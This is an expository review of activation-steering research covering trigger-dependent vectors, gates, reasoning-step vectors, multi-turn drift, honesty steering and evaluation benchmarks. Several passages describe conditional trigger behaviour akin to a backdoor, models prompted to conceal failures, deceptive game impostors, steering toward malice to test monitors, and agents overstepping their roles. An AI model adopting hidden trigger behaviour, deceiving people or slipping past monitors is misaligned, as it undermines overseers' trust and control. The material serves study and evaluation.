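In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained a single vector to make Gemma 3 12B's choices depend on a trigger, without using a gate. They gave the model multiple-choice questions with a safe and a risky option, such as a meme certain to get 100 likes or one that would get either 1,000 or none. The model was meant to choose the risky option if the prompt contained the trigger and the safe option if it didn't. They kept the model's weights fixed and added the vector to the last token before the answer, whether or not the trigger was there. On unseen questions of the same kind, the model followed the rule almost every time.

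Their proposed explanation relies on the attention scores that ordinary refusal vectors barely use. To decide how much to read from each earlier token, a head compares a query, computed from the current token, with a key, computed from each earlier one. A constant vector added to the current token shifts its query by about the same amount each time, but the effect of that shift depends on the keys, and so on what the text contains. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, derived the effect for a vector q added directly to the query with strength λ. If wᵢ and wⱼ are the attention weights on two tokens with keys kᵢ and kⱼ, and d is the number of entries in a key, the new weights satisfy

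w′ᵢ / w′ⱼ = (wᵢ / wⱼ) · exp(λ q · (kᵢ − kⱼ) / √d)

Suppose a head divides its attention equally between a trigger token and one ordinary token, and the expression inside exp( ) equals 2. The ratio of their attention weights rises from 1 to about 7.4, so the trigger token gets 88% of the attention. If the trigger is absent and the remaining keys all match q about equally well, the expression is close to 0 and the attention barely changes. Wang and colleagues suggest that what the head copies from the trigger token happens to point towards risk. The vector would then cause risky behaviour by increasing attention to the trigger.

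To test this, they replaced the last token's queries with those of the unsteered model. Doing this at every layer stopped the trigger from working, so the vector does need to change the queries for the trigger to work. They call this evidence preliminary, and it doesn't test what the head copies from the trigger. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) shows that changing attention is enough to steer a model's truthfulness, using vectors that act only on queries. But the steered heads often attend less to tokens that the model needs for reasoning or for finding information in the text.

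This result doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, who froze the attention scores while steering with a difference-in-means vector. Such a vector isn't optimised to act only in the right cases. Wang and colleagues trained their vector to do that, so the training could find one that works through the queries.

The success was narrow. The model couldn't report that it had a trigger, and it did worse on this test than the original model. Fine-tuning with LoRA also failed the test, so the failure is little evidence against constant vectors in particular. The group's earlier write-up, *interim research report mechanisms of awareness*, describes a more important limit. In the successful version, the model had to choose the safe option whenever the trigger was absent. When it instead had to behave normally in those cases, accuracy on unseen questions was much worse. Most useful rules have this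 second form. A bank's assistant, for example, should discuss everything except the account as it normally would. The trigger was also a fixed piece of text, which is much easier for attention to find than a condition such as "the customer is upset".

### When the condition is hard to detect

The rule can therefore be stored in different places. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, it depended on both the vector and the model's attention. With CAST, the gate holds the condition and the vector holds the behaviour. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), a study of software agents, suggests that the gate can matter more than the vector. It steered agents only when a gate predicted that a human overseer would want to step in. On a Qwen model, failures fell from 86–95 per 200 scenarios to 16–24, and control directions had no effect. On another model, a control direction for writing style worked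 better than the direction for the behaviour itself (89% against 63%). The gate fired at the same moments for every direction, and the study concludes that developers should focus on the gate and find the best direction by trial.

But a gate can use only the information in the model's activations at the layer it reads. Lee and colleagues found that restricting a model to one subject worked better for hate speech, which differs sharply from other topics, than for legal opinions, which overlap with them. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took gates that detect harmful prompts and tested them on kinds of text not used to build them. The CAST gate fired on many ordinary maths questions, presumably because its harmless examples were everyday instructions. Another gate, which compared each prompt with typical harmful and harmless ones, missed many harmful requests.

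Kwon and colleagues' own gate measures how far the activation already points towards refusing, averaged over all layers, and it separated the two groups more consistently. Such a gate strengthens a tendency to refuse that is already present in the model, so it can't be expected to catch a harmful request that doesn't produce that tendency.

The failure can also go unnoticed. When a probe can't separate the two cases, its output tends to stay near 0.5, and DSAS goes back to steering everything at moderate strength. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) describes a gate that failed on the inputs it received in use, a problem that standard tests on held-out data hadn't revealed. The model was tiny and its domain artificial, but the paper's recommendation to count how often the gate fires on the text the system will actually receive applies to any gate.

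For the bank's assistant, a probe could probably learn to detect that a customer has typed a six-digit number. But if the model hasn't compared that number with the correct passcode by the layer where the gate reads, no threshold will separate correct entries from incorrect ones. The bank would do better to check the passcode with ordinary code and use the result to switch the vector on or off.

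## Behaviour that unfolds over steps and turns

The bank's assistant has to make one correct decision about the passcode, but solving an equation takes a series of decisions, each of which depends on how the earlier steps turned out. Squaring both sides of √(x + 6) = x gives x² = x + 6, so x is 3 or −2. Putting −2 back into the original equation gives √4 = −2, which is false, so a careful solver discards −2 and then confirms that 3 works. The solver can only check an answer after finding it, and should discard it only if the check fails. A vector that makes a model check or discard answers more often doesn't encode the order of these steps.

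In a conversation, a behaviour may have to last for twenty replies, and a vector that acts on every word also changes the text the model reads before it writes the next reply.

### Vectors for single reasoning steps

Reasoning models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* studied several that DeepSeek made by distillation (training an existing model on text written by a stronger one). On 100 tasks, five of these models wrote 27.6 sentences on average, compared with 14.4 for five ordinary models. They also used a larger share of their sentences to express uncertainty, test ideas on examples and backtrack (abandon one approach for another).

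To build a vector for each behaviour, the researchers collected reasoning on 500 tasks in ten categories, from mathematical logic to lateral thinking, and had GPT-4o label the passages that showed the behaviour. They subtracted the average activation over the whole dataset from the average over the labelled passages. They included the token just before each passage, where the model moves into the behaviour. They then estimated how much each layer's vector would change the model's next-word predictions, and chose the layer with the largest effect, which was layer 12 in the 32-layer Llama model.

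On 50 tasks not used to build the vectors, adding a vector increased the share of text that showed its behaviour, and subtracting it reduced the share. This worked on models with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters. But the measure doesn't record whether a step comes at the right moment.

### The same vector in two models

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, investigated what a backtracking vector represents. They ran 300 pieces of reasoning by the distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B through that model and through its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and computed a vector from each model's activations at layer 10. The best vectors came from tokens 8 to 13 places before the backtracking began, usually around the start of the previous sentence, so whatever they represent is there before the model writes "wait".

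Adding the base model's vector to the reasoning model caused about as much backtracking as adding the reasoning model's own vector, and the two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.74. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The base model evidently has the direction, but only the reasoning model's later layers turn it into backtracking.

The vector therefore can't simply mean "backtrack now". It doesn't directly promote the words "wait" and "but" either. Vectors from later layers do, but they steer less well. Ward and colleagues conjecture that the vector represents something more abstract, which the two models use differently. It might represent doubt about the argument so far, which even a base model needs to track to predict how a text will continue, but nobody has tested this.

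The direction is also only part of the mechanism. It was present almost everywhere in the reasoning model's text, and its strength at a given word didn't reliably predict backtracking. Ward and colleagues suspect that several such signals work together.

The study covers one pair of models and measures backtracking by the share of words that are "wait" or "hmm", so a base model that reconsidered without using those words would score zero. Random noise also made the reasoning model write "wait" more often, though the vector had a much larger effect. Even so, the result complicates the distinction between triggering a behaviour and supplying one, because the same vector triggered backtracking in the reasoning model but did not produce it in the base model.

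### Taking the timing from another model

If a base model can carry out reasoning steps but doesn't use them in the right situations, an outside signal might trigger them when they are needed. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* tests this with a hybrid in which a base model writes the text and a reasoning model made from it determines when and how to steer.

To get a list of reasoning steps, the researchers first averaged each reasoning model's activations over each sentence it wrote, then trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages, with only 5 to 15 features per model. Each feature groups sentences that serve a similar purpose, such as verifying a result.

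Next they ran the reasoning model's text through the base model and marked every position where the two models predicted different next tokens. At each of these positions, the autoencoder identified the kind of step. They then trained one vector for each kind of step, and a small network that sets the steering strength, to make the base model predict the token the reasoning model had chosen.

The hybrid runs both models on the same text. Where they predict the same next token, the base model generates it without steering. Where they differ, the autoencoder uses the reasoning model's activation to select a kind of step, and the hybrid adds the vector for that step to the base model's activations. In the equation, for example, the base model might be about to present both 3 and −2 as answers where the reasoning model would start a check. The hybrid would then add the checking vector, and the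 base model could do the substitution itself.

The researchers measured how much of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model the hybrid closed:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning − base)

On grade-school problems, for instance, one base model answered 71.5% correctly, the hybrid 90.7% and the reasoning model 93.4%. The hybrid therefore recovered 19.2 of the 21.9 points between the base and reasoning models, or 88%. The table shows the results on 500 harder mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by rewarding its good attempts.

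| Base model | Training of the reasoning model | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning | Recovery | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | RL | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | RL | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | RL | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Distillation | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | 6% | 12.0% |
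| Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | 1% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distillation | 63.4 | 69.5 | 97.0 | 18% | 12.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% | 23.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Both | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% | 22.7% |

On three mathematics tests, the hybrids recovered an average of about 76% of the gap for the four models trained by reinforcement learning. The study's headline average for distilled models is 11%, which seems to include the model trained by both methods, because the four purely distilled models average about 8%.

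The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones. The Llama row fits Ward and colleagues' experiment on the same two models, where no backtracking vector worked in the base model.

Comparing distillation with reinforcement learning is uneven, because the distilled models often had far more to recover. At 1.5 billion parameters, the distilled model answered 93.4% of these problems correctly and the one trained by reinforcement learning 58.6%. The two 32-billion-parameter comparisons are the fairest, since training raised accuracy from about 61% to above 95% in both. There the hybrid gained 20.7 points with reinforcement learning and 5.4 with distillation. This doesn't prove that distillation teaches new steps, because the search for vectors may have worked less well on distilled models, as the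 researchers acknowledge. Distilled models also differ from their base models at more positions, so the same small number of vectors had to account for more differences.

### Where the order comes from

Tests on two of the reinforcement-learning pairs show how much timing matters. The full hybrid recovered about 77% of the gap for both. Applying the vector for a randomly chosen step reduced recovery to between 20% and 28%. Steering at random positions reduced it to −8% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 28% for the larger one. Replacing the trained vectors with random directions made the hybrids perform worse than the unsteered base models.

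The trained vectors are therefore necessary, but they help little when applied at the wrong moments. A vector for checking contains no information about whether there is an answer to check. The hybrid gets that information from the reasoning model's activations, which depend on all the text so far. The vector only has to start the step. Once the base model has begun to substitute −2 into the equation, it can continue from the equation itself. On the reinforcement-learning pairs, the base model wrote about 88% to 95% of the tokens without steering.

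However, the hybrid gets a lot of help from the reasoning model, which affects it through its different predictions of the next token, its selection of the kind of step, and the training of the network that sets the strength. The researchers argue that a few vectors applied this rarely can't carry the answers themselves, and the test with random directions supports this. But the study doesn't show that a simple rule could time the steps. The timing comes from a complete reasoning model that runs alongside the base model, so the hybrid is useful for studying reasoning but doesn't save compute. For the larger models, about half the gap on the harder problems remained, so either the list of steps is incomplete or some of what reinforcement learning teaches doesn't fit into steps and timing. The evidence covers only mathematics, since the steps the autoencoders found were biased towards calculation.

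### Confidence and the decision to stop

A solver also has to decide when to stop checking. Reasoning models are bad at this, according to Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. They studied three 32-billion-parameter models on mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. In about 87% of attempts, the model never changed its answer, yet it stated an answer about eight times on average before it stopped.

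They built two vectors to find out what makes a model stop. For the confidence vector, they interrupted the model after each proposed answer, added a sentence asking how confident it was on a scale from 0 to 9, and took the difference in mean activations between high and low ratings. For the commitment vector, they took the average activation at final proposals and subtracted the average at proposals after which the model continued.

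The confidence and commitment vectors had about the same effect on the probability that a word such as "wait" or "but" would come right after a proposal. On Qwen 3 32B, the difference between steering up and steering down was 0.645 for confidence and 0.641 for commitment. But the commitment vector had much less effect on the models' ratings, which it moved by 0.6 to 1.2 points between the two directions, compared with 4.3 to 6.1 for the confidence vector.

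The two vectors are nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028. When the researchers converted them directly into words, the confidence vector gave words such as "flawless" at one end and "questionable" at the other. The commitment vector gave "However" and "But" at its negative end, and in one model its top word at the positive end was the start of the marker that closes the reasoning. Confidence apparently helps lead a model to stop, while the commitment vector seems to act closer to the words with which the model stops or continues. A developer who tested only whether the model stops would have found the two vectors equivalent.

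Cheng and colleagues then steered continuously, starting from a proposal in the middle of the reasoning. Adding confidence shortened the rest by 1,323 tokens on average and removed about four further proposals, while subtracting it added 2,511 tokens and almost five proposals. Accuracy hardly changed. The stable accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that would have repeated the same answer eight times loses little accuracy by stopping after the fourth.

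Steering from the first word is a harder test because the vector also acts while the model is planning. At low strength, it shortened reasoning by 8% to 20% but lowered average accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points. On a competition with hard problems, Olmo 3 32B dropped from 80.8% to 75.8%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that early confidence makes the model skip backtracking it needed. Waiting 5,000 tokens before steering brought Olmo back to 79.2% but halved the reduction in length. On the distilled model, the delay lowered the competition score further, from 60.8% to 58.3%. These differences amount to a few solutions each, so they are weak evidence about any one model. A fixed delay is also a crude way to time steering, because 5,000 tokens may be half of one solution and more than the whole of another.

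Without steering, the two models trained with reinforcement learning were more likely to stop when their activations lay further along the confidence direction (correlations of 0.49 and 0.64). In the distilled model the correlation was zero, although steering worked there too. Steering along a direction can therefore control a decision even when the model doesn't normally use that direction to make it.

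### Twenty turns of conversation

A constant vector should have an advantage over a prompt in long conversations, because it acts on every new word, while an instruction at the start makes up less and less of what the model reads. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) compared the two over 20 turns with Qwen3-8B. They steered towards five concepts, such as islands or negative criticism of art, in six conversations each. The conversations opened with a request and continued with a fixed series of questions that made sense only in light of earlier replies.

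Their own method removes unwanted content from the steering vector. It starts with the difference between a concept's average activation and the average over many concepts. It then keeps only the directions along which the concept's activations lie far from this overall average and those of other concepts don't. Suppose the difference is (3, 2). Along the first direction, the average squared distance from the overall average is 9 for the concept and 1 for the other concepts. Along the second, it is 4 for the concept and 6 for the others. Subtracting gives 8 and −2, so the method keeps the first direction and drops the second, and the vector becomes (3, 0). The dropped part probably came from something common to many examples, such as their topic or length. When the researchers deliberately filled the examples with one topic, the steering score fell by 46% for the unfiltered vector and 12%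 for the filtered one.

A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 2 for the concept and for fluency. The table gives the percentage of replies that scored at least 1, averaged over the first three and the last three turns.

| Method | Shows the concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 | 36 → 10 |
| Covariance method | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 | 93 → 80 |
| Prompting | 91 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 71 |
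| Unsteered | 2 → 2 | 100 → 100 | 2 → 2 |

The prompted model stayed fluent but gradually dropped the concept. Steering with the difference-in-means vector kept the concept at the same level, but the text degenerated into repeated phrases. The covariance method also lost some fluency but ended ahead of prompting.

The method's lead over prompting is small given that each method was tested on only 30 conversations. The prompting was weak, because the model received one general instruction at the start. A reminder every few turns might have kept the concept present with almost no extra effort. The comparison also puts ordinary steering at a disadvantage, because the researchers chose each method's strength by its performance on the first reply. At that strength, the difference-in-means vector was already producing broken text in a third of its early replies. Weaker steering would have shown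 less of the concept but might have lasted longer. All five concepts are subjects or kinds of content, so the test doesn't show that a disposition such as malice would last as well.

### How repetition builds up

A constant vector pushes the model towards the same words at every position, whatever it has already written. In a single short reply, the effect may be only a slight overuse of certain phrases. But those phrases stay in the conversation, and language models tend to continue patterns they find in the text. The model also reuses the keys and values it computed for earlier tokens, which come from steered activations. The vector therefore influences each new word both directly and through the earlier text and stored values it has already changed.

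Bigelow and colleagues' formula, in which steering and examples in the prompt both add to the log-odds of a concept, gives a rough size for this effect. With the constants used earlier, the model starts at log-odds of −4. If the vector adds 4, the first reply shows the concept half the time. Four earlier replies that show it act as four examples and add √4 = 2, which raises the probability to 88%. Sixteen add 4 and raise it to 98%, so a strength that was right for the first reply would be too high for the seventeenth.

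Bigelow and colleagues didn't study conversations, and the 20-turn results only partly support this extension, which predicts that a concept becomes more common as a conversation goes on. The concept became slightly more common with the covariance method but stayed at about 50% with the difference-in-means vector. Some of the looping may also come from how Xenos and colleagues generated the replies. They always picked the most probable next token, which makes it hard for a model to leave a loop. They suggest reducing the steering strength as a conversation gets longer.

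### Steering towards a target

An alternative to a fixed schedule is to let each activation determine the push it gets. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, compared constant steering with two methods of this kind. A simple classifier first finds the boundary m between, say, honest and dishonest activations along a direction v̂ of length 1. Activations on the honest side stay as they are. For the others, with ρ = h · v̂, the target method moves the activation to a fixed value s, and the mirror method reflects it across the boundary:

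target: h′ = h + (s − ρ)v̂

mirror: h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂

Suppose m = 2, s = 5 and α = 1, and constant steering adds 3. The table shows where three activations end up along v̂.

| Before | Constant | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 1.9 | 4.9 | 5 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 4 |

Constant steering pushes the last activation further even though it was already on the honest side. The mirror method barely moves an activation that is only just on the wrong side, while the target method moves it almost as far as it moves the worst one. Activation capping, which Lu and colleagues used against drift away from the Assistant, also leaves activations beyond a threshold unchanged.

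Herbster and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B a system prompt (a standing instruction that applies to the whole conversation) telling it to conceal its own failures or to dismiss people's feelings, so their vectors had to counteract the instruction in every reply. In single replies, the average honesty score was 24 out of 100 with the malicious prompt and 93 with an honest one. With the malicious prompt, constant steering raised the score to 75, the target method to 77 and the mirror method to 62. The compassion score started at 25, and the same three methods raised it to 78, 75 and 71 respectively.

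They then ran longer conversations between the steered model and an unsteered copy that played the user. In 20 conversations of five turns, the steered model was an agent that had, for example, published a company's secret access key, and the user asked about one aspect of the failure at a time. In 40 conversations of ten turns, the user was in emotional distress. All three methods restored honesty and compassion throughout, but coherence declined over the ten-turn conversations under constant steering and not under the other two methods.

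Constant steering also led to the most repetition and the mirror method to the least, with the target method in between. The researchers counted sentences that closely resembled one from an earlier turn and four-word sequences that had already appeared. Both counts rise in any long conversation because there is more earlier text to match, so they need to be compared with the unsteered model's counts. In the honesty conversations, repetition under the mirror method was close to that of the unsteered model with an honest prompt. The models chose words with some randomness in these conversations, so the repetition under constant steering did not come only from always picking the most probable token.

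The order of the methods matches the worked example, since the mirror method changes activations least and gave the lowest honesty score. Part of the mirror method's advantage may come from weaker steering. The target method is less restrained than its name suggests, because its best setting for honesty was 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest reply. These standard deviations are for averages over whole replies, which vary much less than single tokens, but the target was still far from typical.

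For all three methods, the honesty effect depended heavily on steering the prompt as well as the reply. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the reply, honesty scores reached just 38 to 42. Yap's agent is an extreme case of the same pattern, since steering only its replies had no detectable effect. A vector switched on late in a long conversation may therefore do little about what the model has already read.

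The honesty vector also worked in Among Us, a game in which a few players are secretly impostors who win by deceiving the rest of the crew. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the two impostors towards honesty, the crew's share of wins rose from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror method. Impostors who play badly for any reason also lose, so we can't tell from the win rate alone whether honesty made the difference.

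### A trained adapter

*DIAL* (2026) lets a small trained network choose both the direction and the threshold for each token. The network reads the text of an instruction and the 16 most recent steered activations. If the current activation is already past the threshold, it stays as it is, and otherwise the network moves it there and may adjust its length. The researchers trained the network to imitate what the model would write if it followed the instruction more or less closely:

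p_α ∝ p_without^(1 − α) · p_with^α

Here p_without and p_with are a word's probabilities without and with the instruction in the prompt, and α is the level of adherence to that instruction. If an instruction to write like Shakespeare raises the probability of "thee" from 0.1 to 0.2, then at α = 2 its weight is 0.2²/0.1 = 0.4, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The network thus learns from examples at many strengths, whereas an ordinary contrast set only has examples with and without the behaviour. It was trained only on single replies, but its effect reportedly also lasts in longer conversations, where the effect of an instruction given once tends to fade.

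Even this flexible kind of steering has trouble with exact timing. On Gemma 2 9B, without the instruction in the prompt, *DIAL* at α = 2 satisfied 85.4% of requirements about upper and lower case, compared with 71.9% for prompting, and 87.9% of those about punctuation, compared with 90.9%. But it satisfied only 10.5% of requirements to put a particular word at a particular place, compared with 89.5% for prompting. Case and punctuation requirements apply throughout a reply, whereas placing a word requires the model to keep track of where it is, as a solver has to know whether there is already an answer to check.

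### Agents that keep to their part

Some systems avoid the problem by leaving the order of events to ordinary software. In ChatDev, for example, several copies of a model write a program together in roles such as chief executive, programmer and reviewer, and a fixed workflow determines who acts when. The agents still sometimes do one another's work, as when a reviewer rewrites the code instead of commenting on it. *Mind Your Own Role* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used steering to prevent this.

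For each role, they computed a vector by averaging the change in activations when they added the role's instructions to a task. The vector represents the effect of those instructions, which also stay in the prompt. They trained a probe on examples of agents that kept to their role and agents that overstepped it. The probe's output scales the steering strength at every token, as in the toxicity method of Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues. An agent that keeps to its role therefore gets almost no steering, which should also limit the build-up of repetition.

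With Qwen2.5-7B playing every role in ChatDev, steering reduced the number of agent contributions that overstepped a role from 987 to 132 on a benchmark of software tasks. Fine-tuning with LoRA left 196, and having a judge model check each contribution and request a new one left 257. In a second system, with a Llama model, steering reduced the number from 423 to 114. Yang and colleagues had built the vectors and probes on a different set of software tasks, so memorised examples don't explain the result. The average quality score of the finished programs also rose by 10% to 11%, so steering didn't just make the agents less active.

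## How to test whether a vector has captured a whole behaviour

Suppose a developer steers a model towards malice to check whether a monitoring system notices. The developer lists five facets of malice, writes test questions for each one, and has a judge model score the replies from 0 to 100. Two candidate vectors get these average scores:

| Facet | Vector A | Vector B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending theft | 90 | 48 |
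| Mocking the user | 90 | 48 |
| Lying about facts | 20 | 48 |
| Taking revenge | 20 | 48 |
| Manipulating the user | 20 | 48 |
| Average | 48 | 48 |
| Facets at 40 or above | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The two vectors would get the same single malice score, but counting the facets that reach 40 shows the difference between them. A monitor that catches every reply produced with vector A may still miss lying or manipulation.

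The count depends on the threshold. At 50, vector A still captures two facets and vector B captures none, because B expresses every facet only moderately. The developer should fix the threshold before seeing any results, ideally at the score where human readers agree that a reply shows the facet, and report the separate scores too. The developer should also compare each score with the unsteered score. If the model already scores 45 for mockery without steering, a steered score of 48 means the vector barely increased it.

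You still can't tell from separate scores whether the facets occur together. If lies appear in 48% of replies and friendliness in 48%, the two could occur together in 48% of replies or in none, and a con artist needs both at once. The judge should score each reply on every facet. A malicious character won't show all five facets in every reply, so the joint test needs questions that leave room for several. For example, if someone admits to losing a friend's savings and asks what to do next, a malicious assistant could mock and mislead them in the same reply. Scoring every facet on every reply also exposes caricature, such as a model that mocks people who ask for a bread recipe.

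### Seven checks

Even a good set of facet scores can have the wrong cause. These checks each rule out a different mistake:

| Check | Mistake it catches |
|---|---|
| Leave some facets out of the contrast set | The vector reproduces its examples, not the disposition |
| Test on tasks unlike the extraction prompts | The vector works only in one format or on one subject |
| Add random vectors of equal length | Any disturbance of that size would have the same effect |
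| Ask for the behaviour in a prompt | The vector brings out less than the model can do |
| Score behaviours that nobody targeted | The vector changes far more than the disposition |
| Remove the direction as well as adding it | The model has other routes to the behaviour |
| Choose the strength on separate data | A lucky setting inflates the score |

For the first check, the developer can build five vectors, each from four of the facets, and test each one on the facet left out. If the left-out facet always stays near its unsteered score, the vectors capture only what was in the examples. Nadaf's contrast between reckless and cautious speakers, which contained no malicious replies, is an extreme version of this check.

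Changing the task can matter as much as changing the facet. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice questions to build vectors for targets such as the five main personality traits and power seeking. At moderate strengths, the vectors shifted two Llama models in the intended direction on unseen questions from the same collection, but made no obvious difference on 540 new questions written to resemble real use, such as whether leaders should centralise decisions during a crisis. Some vectors may still have transferred, because the researchers averaged these results over all their targets and multiplied each behaviour score by a coherence score. For example, if a behaviour score rises from 0.4 to 0.6 while coherence falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the product stays at 0.36. Style vectors also changed in strength when researchers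 applied them to summaries and emails instead of short questions.

One random vector is not enough for the third check, because random vectors differ widely in their effects. With 20 of them, the developer can test whether the real vector raises a facet more than any of the random ones does. A vector with no special connection to the facet would come first out of 21 about 5% of the time. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a stricter control in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* They shuffle which examples count as positive and negative before taking the difference in means. The resulting vector comes from the same texts as the real one but carries no consistent information about the concept. If the developer scales it to the real vector's length, any remaining difference in effect should come from the labels.

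The prompting baseline helps explain why a facet of the behaviour is missing under steering. If the model manipulates people when asked to but not when steered, it has the ability and the vector fails to elicit it. If neither works, the model may lack the ability, or safety training may suppress it. For a fair comparison, the instruction should be tuned on the same data as the steering strength.

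For the removal check, the developer starts with a model that already shows all five facets of the behaviour because of a prompt or fine-tuning, then ablates the vector's direction. If mockery disappears and lying continues, the model can lie without that direction, which a test that only adds the vector would not show.

Picking the strength with the best score can overstate how well a vector works. Suppose a vector's true score is 0.50 at each of 14 strengths, and each measurement has a random error of about 0.10. If the errors are independent, the best of the 14 measurements will be about 0.67 on average. Measuring the chosen strength again on new questions removes this bias. The developer should also use a single strength for all the facets. If theft needs a strength of 2 and manipulation needs 6, no single strength produces the whole disposition, but a test that tunes each facet separately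 would report full coverage. According to *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), earlier steering benchmarks don't directly test whether a method stays reliable across scenarios at one fixed setting.

### AxBench and the lead of prompting

The best-known benchmark applies some of these checks on a large scale. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested steering towards 500 concepts on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A judge model gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for showing the concept, for staying relevant to the instruction and for fluency. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the three:

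score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

A reply that scores 2, 1 and 1 gets 1.2 overall, and a reply that scores 0 on any of the three gets 0. A reply that repeats "bridge, bridge, bridge" therefore gets 0, even though it shows the concept of a bridge. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 strengths on five instructions, then reported the best strength's score on five other instructions. Five instructions is a small sample for choosing among 14 strengths, but using separate instructions for the reported score prevents the selection bonus described above.

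Prompting scored 0.894 on average, LoRA 0.615, difference in means 0.239 and sparse autoencoder features 0.165. Difference in means steered poorly even though it was among the best methods at detecting whether a text contained a concept. Yap's risk-calibration vector also detected well without steering well.

Later methods narrowed the gap. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained a steering vector on pairs of replies to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. While the vector is added, at strengths drawn at random, training makes the reply with the concept more likely than the other. While the model runs with that direction removed, training does the opposite. The method, called RePS, thus prepares one vector for both addition and removal. The combined scores at two layers of each model were:

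| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| Vector trained with RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

The trained vector beat prompting in one of the four settings and reached 83% of prompting's score in another. Prompting gained much more than the vector did from the larger model. On Gemma 3 27B, prompting scored 1.547 and the trained vector scored 1.269.

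The same researchers tested whether subtracting the vector could stop the model from mentioning a concept when users tried to elicit it. An instruction to avoid the concept worked better than the vector under ordinary conditions (1.447 against 1.100 on the 9B model at layer 20), but the vector worked better when users told the model to ignore its instructions. On Gemma 3 27B, in a test with 20 rules about the form or content of a reply, an instruction placed before the user's message scored 0.275 and the vector 0.734. Testing only with cooperative users can therefore make prompting look more dependable than it is.

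### The 2026 case for sparse autoencoders

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underrated sparse autoencoders because its feature labels, which were written by a language model, were poor. They instead matched features with the tags that people had put on their posts in Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball". They kept the 50 best matches per forum and steered Gemma 2 9B by holding each chosen feature at a fixed value.

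On several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, far above the earlier results for sparse autoencoders but still below prompting. However, the LoRA score was measured on AxBench's original concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen did not run LoRA on theirs. Prompting also scored higher on the new labels than on the old ones, which suggests that the new concepts were easier. The results support their subtitle's claim that sparse autoencoders "*can* outperform simple baselines", at least for well-chosen features and subjects like baseball. The experiments did not test whether a feature can produce a disposition.

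### Broad intentions and exact words

AxBench also provides little evidence about dispositions. Its concepts come from the labels of sparse-autoencoder features, and Wu, Arora and colleagues acknowledge that these labels often describe single tokens and miss higher-level abstractions.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, built a benchmark called SteerEval that varies how specific the target is. It covers personality, sentiment and language features, each at three levels with eight concepts per level. In personality, a first-level target is to express autonomy, a second-level target is to express it through self-directed choice, and a third-level target is to use the word "self-authored". A judge scored concept, relevance and fluency from 0 to 4, and the researchers combined them with a harmonic mean as in AxBench. They chose each strength on separate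 validation questions. Averaging their Gemma 2 9B scores over the three domains gives:

| Method | What to express | How to express it | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompting, without examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Difference in means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Vector trained with RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

(The paper's text gives somewhat lower averages for some levels, such as 2.76 for the difference in means at the first level, but they don't match its own detailed scores.)

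In SteerEval, the difference in means did as well as prompting on broad intentions but hardly better than no steering on exact wording, which fits the earlier conjecture about qualities that any sentence can show. The choice of concepts can therefore determine whether steering appears to work. In AxBench, the difference in means scored less than a third as much as prompting, but the two benchmarks differ in more than their concepts. SteerEval's positive and negative examples answer the same question in nearly the same words, while AxBench's negative examples answer unrelated instructions, which lets more irrelevant content into the vector.

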